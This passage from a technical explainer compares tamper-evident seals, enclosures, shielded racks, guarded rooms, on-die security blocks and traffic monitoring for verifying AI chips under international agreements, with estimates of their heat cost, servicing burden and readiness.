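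Only the chipmaker could bond the layer to the die. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for the new hardware to dominate frontier AI development, including the time for older chips to become obsolete. A server builder could lay a separate sheet on a bare-die chip much sooner, but the owner would have to accept the extra joint, and everyone else would have to trust the builder.

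### A lid that can sense

The lid is an obvious place for a sensor on accelerators that have a lid, though Petrie and Aarne do not discuss it. The chipmaker could run sensing wires through the lid's metal or around its rim and connect them to the substrate. With very thin insulation, this would raise the chip's temperature by only about 1 K.

The main advantage is that the sensor could stay in place when a technician removed the cold plate, so the unknown number of removals would matter much less.

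The sensor would also have to work while the accelerator was in a warehouse or on a truck. A battery would probably have to go on the circuit board, away from the heat, and the chip would have to treat a disconnected battery as an attack. The lid could instead supply a key from its own electrical properties, as Immler's covers do, but it would have to produce the same key whether it was hot or cold.

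A sensing lid does not help protect the H100 or the TPUv4, which have no lids, and it would not suit the reported CoWoP design either. It also leaves the underside of the package open. For an operator who would otherwise remove the lid, the temperature penalty is much higher than 1 K, because the seal prevents the 14 to 20°C reduction that Frore expects from delidding.

A microchannel lid is also the cold plate, so an attacker could no longer reach the silicon by unbolting the cooler. Eliminating the joint above the lid would make a Rubin run about 4 K cooler, which is more than a thin sensor would add. The top would have only two openings, both coolant ports, and solid metal would separate the channels behind them from the die.

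Repairs would be harder. If a channel clogged and flushing did not clear it, the operator would have to replace the accelerator along with its cooler or send both back to the factory. The chipmaker and its cooling supplier would also have to develop the sensor and the lid together.

### A shell around the chip and its cold plate

A shell that encloses both the chip and the cold plate avoids the problem at the chip face. The coolant carries the heat out through pipes in the wall, so the chip runs no hotter than before. Because hardly any heat crosses the wall itself, the maker could build it from the plastic mesh and resin used in existing security modules, materials that are unusable over the die.

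Parts that the coolant does not reach could still overheat. Power converters, memory modules and network chips often rely on fans, which cannot bring outside air into a closed shell. A box with one square meter of surface loses roughly 10 watts to still air for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings, so it sheds only about 200 watts at a 20-degree difference. Rubin's main rack system should leave little heat for the air to remove, since one cold-plate assembly already covers the whole board. Older trays that are only partly liquid-cooled would need more cold plates or a small radiator inside the shell.

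Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting the pipes with a barrier that lets liquid through but keeps tools out. A fine metal mesh could do this, but it would also catch debris. Nobody could clean it without opening the shell, so the operator would need a finer, replaceable filter outside.

A server builder or an outside company could make such a shell for existing boards without changing the chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Florentine F, 2025) proposes a version in which the heatsink, backplate and case form one tamper-responsive unit that a manufacturer builds and certifies as a whole. The experiments, on an older Nvidia P100, tested only whether the unit's response would destroy the chip, not how well the unit senses an attack or cools a working GPU.

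Petrie and Aarne also describe a shell that no coolant enters or leaves. The liquid inside circulates in a closed loop and passes its heat to outside liquid through a heat exchanger at the wall. An attacker who got into the outer pipes would still have to get through the exchanger's plates and then the inner loop. The inner coolant should also stay cleaner, which would help keep the cold plates from clogging.

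The exchanger needs a temperature difference to work. If the difference is 5 K, a Rubin on 45°C coolant runs 5 K hotter, or has to drop from 2,400 watts to 2,160 to stay at 95°C. However, liquid-cooled data centers usually have an exchanger already, between the building's water and the coolant that reaches the chips. A boundary around a rack and its own exchanger would therefore make cooling little or no worse. A sealed tray would need a second exchanger and a pump, and any spare pump would have to be inside from the start.

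### Air through metal foam

Many accelerators in use are air-cooled, so their enclosures must let air through. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam, whose winding pores leave no straight line of sight to the chip. A radio sensor inside would record the foam's exact shape and detect changes to it. This could protect air-cooled H100 servers that their owners will not convert to liquid cooling.

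The foam would obstruct the airflow. A 10-kilowatt server needs about 0.6 cubic meters of air per second if the air warms by 15 K on its way through. If the foam at the inlet and outlet adds 200 pascals of resistance and the fans are 40 percent efficient, they would draw an extra 300 watts, or 3 percent of the server's power. An operator could probably accept that, but the foam would also collect dust, so someone would have to clean or replace it without giving an attacker a chance to do the same.

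A thin, flexible probe can also follow the pores through the foam, so the design depends on the radio sensor, which fans can disturb. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study by MIRI, a US nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, proposes a simpler way to block the line of sight. Air, water and cables enter its enclosure through conduits with at least two right-angle bends.

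### How much liquid cooling helps

One argument for liquid cooling is that two pipes are easier to guard than a path for air, which needs a much larger opening. A tray with four Rubins and their supporting parts produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, and removing it takes about 15 liters of coolant per minute. At 2 meters per second, that flow fits through a pipe 1.3 centimeters across. Air moving at 5 meters per second would need an opening of about 1,200 square centimeters, roughly 1,000 times the area of the pipe and big enough for a person to reach through.

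The difference in layout may matter even more. Cooling air has to flow over the heatsink, so a tool inserted along the air path reaches the space that holds the chip. Coolant stays inside metal throughout, so a tool inserted along its path is still inside a pipe, and the attacker has to cut through the pipe or the base of the cold plate to reach anything. The pipes and cold plate therefore act as part of the enclosure wall. Designs that bring water into contact with the silicon lose this advantage, because the pipe leads directly to the die.

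The objection to sealing the tray is that power and data cables must cross the enclosure wall as well as coolant. At around 50 volts, a common supply voltage in AI racks, a 10-kilowatt tray draws about 200 amperes, so it needs thick conductors as well as fast data links to the other trays. A maker can close a mesh tightly around a solid cable, so these connections need not leave a gap for a tool. But however the chip is cooled, an attacker can still interfere with the power supply or read unencrypted data from a cable without opening the enclosure.

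The connections are a bigger problem if the seal must also stop an owner from secretly exchanging data with the chips. MIRI warns that coolant, metal pipes and power cables can all carry signals across a wall. It proposes passing the coolant through a transparent tank, where it falls through open air. This interrupts the signal and would expose any cable hidden in the pipe. The coolant would lose its pressure in the tank, though, so the enclosure would probably need its own pump.

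MIRI accepts that some signals will get out and aims to limit them to a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. A seal meant only to reveal drilling or opening doesn't need to block these signals, so liquid cooling helps it more than it helps an enclosure that must also prevent secret communication.

### Trays, racks and rooms

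Larger enclosures should be quicker to develop because they need not fit closely around a particular chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest matching a standard size, such as Nvidia's open MGX rack design, so that one enclosure could suit several products. A sealed rack would also keep the NVLink connections inside, so the GPUs might not have to use 3 percent of their computing power to encrypt them. But an attacker who defeats one enclosure reaches every accelerator in it, and the larger surface leaves more room for flaws. A larger enclosure would also have more failures inside it, about two a year for a 72-GPU rack at the middle failure rate.

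The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires shielded racks for the systems that handle a company's most sensitive models. The racks must meet NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification for enclosures that block radio signals. They keep signals from leaking out, but they don't necessarily detect drilling. The standard separately requires tamper protection for the accelerators, covering the compute cores and any memory that holds unencrypted data. A company that followed it would still have to work out how to provide that protection at the chip or tray.

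It is unclear whether a working AI rack can meet the full specification. MIRI cites tests in which enclosures built to it reduced signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, but those enclosures did not have to let through the airflow, heavy power cables and many optical links of an AI rack. The SL5 draft, published in March 2026, leaves open whether a reduced specification would be enough, whether to isolate the rack, room or building, and how to separate cooling and power systems that serve more than one protected area.

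MIRI's own proposal is cheaper but has weaker shielding. Sheet metal would enclose a group of eight racks on at least five sides, with doors for maintenance. Radio jammers, sensors and inspections would make up for the weaker shielding. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. Filters for the power cables would probably cost the most. The estimate leaves out guards and inspectors, who would have to be paid for as long as the agreement lasted.

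A whole room can also be the boundary. The SL5 rooms follow US rules for handling classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must be continuous, and the builder has to keep the barrier intact wherever pipes, ducts or cables pass through. People enter through double-door vestibules, at least two authorized people must be present at all times, and guards have to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the classified material is stored. None of this makes a chip hotter, and technicians can replace a cold plate in the normal way while others watch.

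These rules assume that the owner wants to keep intruders out. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief certifies the room, though the draft raises the question of whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Under a treaty, the owner may be the attacker, so other parties would need their own guards, cameras or inspectors. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, proposes combining tamper-evident cameras whose footage third parties could view with access records that outsiders can verify and cryptographic proof of what code the chips are running.

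### Designs that rely less on a seal

Sealing a chip would matter less if an attacker gained little by opening it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" through the die. Each controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and stops it when the block's usage allowance runs out. To extend the allowance, the block generates a random number, an authorized party signs a license valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature.

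An attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas finding one weakness is usually enough. The main design keeps no secret on the chip, so there is no key to steal. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. The design adds no layer over the die, so its effect on cooling should be negligible.

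Ansari doubts that the transistor budget is realistic. Smart cards and payment terminals need extra circuits to resist attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage, and Petrie's estimate seems to leave little room for such circuits. Ansari also argues that a single processor in a hardened enclosure is easier to protect than blocks exposed all over the chip, but becomes a single point of failure. Petrie lists secure enclosures among the extra defenses against physical tampering, so the two approaches can work together.

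The blocks control whether a chip runs, but they do not report what it computes or protect model weights or a key that signs usage reports. Because they have to be built into the chip from the start, they could reduce the need for a seal on future chips with an operating license but would not help with the millions of accelerators already in use.

Monitoring traffic outside the chip could cover existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device on the links between a data center and the outside world. It sends inspectors a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the content. The owner keeps the original data, and the inspectors can later demand samples and have a separate facility check them against the fingerprints. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment,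 so the two sides do not need a chip that both trust.

The device adds no heat and touches no accelerator, but someone still has to make sure that no data leaves by another route. Cankaya and colleagues leave this to physical monitoring of the facility, which they assume is in place. They also find that data could be hidden in the permitted traffic, through slight variations in a model's answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send out 40 megabits per second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the answers exactly repeatable could prevent much of this leakage.

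Proposals differ on how far to trust tamper-proof hardware. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues for putting a tamper-proof enclosure and a guarantee processor directly on AI chips, because cheap ways to undermine monitoring remain unless security extends to the hardware. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, by contrast calls full protection against a highly capable tamperer unlikely in the near future, "if ever", and treats seals as one layer among guards, cameras, network monitors and random inspections.

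Cankaya wants a system that people can install within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1 percent. A new seal on the chip face could not meet that schedule. Cankaya's approach is more realistic for accelerators already in data centers, if they stay where inspectors can watch them. IFP's approach is better once chips are scattered, stolen or in countries that refuse inspectors.

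*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only four include on-chip verification mechanisms. Koopmanschap and Barten think a monitored facility can prevent violations even if the technical checks leave some doubt, because the operator can cut power to all the chips from a single point. This safeguard is reliable as long as the inspectors have access and the host government lets them use it.

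### When evidence of tampering is enough

The case for a modest seal depends on who might attack it. Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware, which existing security features can address. Well-funded groups outside government could attack some chips physically. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would cost too much.

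Ansari concludes that the protection can be imperfect, but it must make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other private groups, and it must leave traces if a state tampers with its chips. In Ansari's view, the larger danger from states is a backdoor added during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. A seal would not help with that, because the flaw would already be in the chip when the seal was applied.

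Random inspection makes this standard practical. If a fraction *p* of the seals show tampering and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an owner has tampered with 1,000 of 100,000 accelerators. Inspectors who check 300 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, if they never miss a broken seal. If they miss half of the broken seals, they have to check about 600 for the same chance. If the owner tampered with only 100 accelerators, inspectors have to check about 3,000, even if they never miss a broken seal.

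The seal's position affects how difficult these checks are. An inspector can look at the outside of a sealed tray in a minute or two. To look at a layer under a cold plate, a technician has to shut down the accelerator and detach the plate, which may cause faults. A seal on the chip face would therefore need to report its condition electronically, and inspectors would have to trust the circuit that reports it.

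Tamper evidence does not stop an owner who breaks the agreement openly, and a broken seal does not show who broke it or why. Cankaya recommends that the parties agree in advance on how to investigate an anomaly, because detection will not deter owners who can always blame a malfunction.

Petrie and Aarne nonetheless put a tamper-evident enclosure first in their development plan. They estimate that engineers could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centers with 2 to 10 person-years of work and have a usable design within one to three years. Under the plan, outside experts would try to defeat the seal, and a study would examine how often accelerators need maintenance.

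The table compares the options, assuming liquid cooling except where it mentions air. The temperatures are estimates for a Rubin at full power.

| Option | Heat cost | What still crosses the boundary | Servicing | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon sensing layer on the die | About 8 K as a separate sheet, perhaps 1–2 K if bonded | Power and data, from below | A separate sheet comes loose with the cold plate; a bonded one stays | No known test at accelerator power; bonding requires the chipmaker |
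| Sensing lid | About 1 K, but rules out delidding | Power and data, from below | Cold plate can come off freely | No known prototype; requires the chipmaker |
| Microchannel lid with a sensor | Possibly cooler than today's lid | Two coolant ports, power and data | A blocked channel may mean replacing the package | The lid itself is still in development |
| Shell with coolant pipes | None at the chip; other parts may need cold plates | Pipes, power and data | Any work inside breaks the seal | Could fit existing boards; needs a full-power test |
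| Shell with a closed inner loop | About 5 K for a tray; little or none for a rack with its own exchanger | Heat, power and data | Pumps are inside the seal | Standard cooling parts, but no known prototype |
| Air-cooled shell with metal foam | About 3% more power for fans | Air, power and data | Foam collects dust | Paper design; radio sensing is at the prototype stage |
| Shielded rack or group of racks | None at the chip | Pipes, power, data and doors | Possible through doors, under supervision | Shielded enclosures exist; the full specification may be impractical for AI racks |
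| Guarded room or data center | None | People, equipment and all utilities | Normal work under observation | Cameras, guards and inspections are available now |
| Security blocks in the die | Negligible | Not a boundary | No effect | Requires new chips |
| Monitoring of outside traffic | None | Needs a guarded building to block other routes | No effect | Paper design using available parts |
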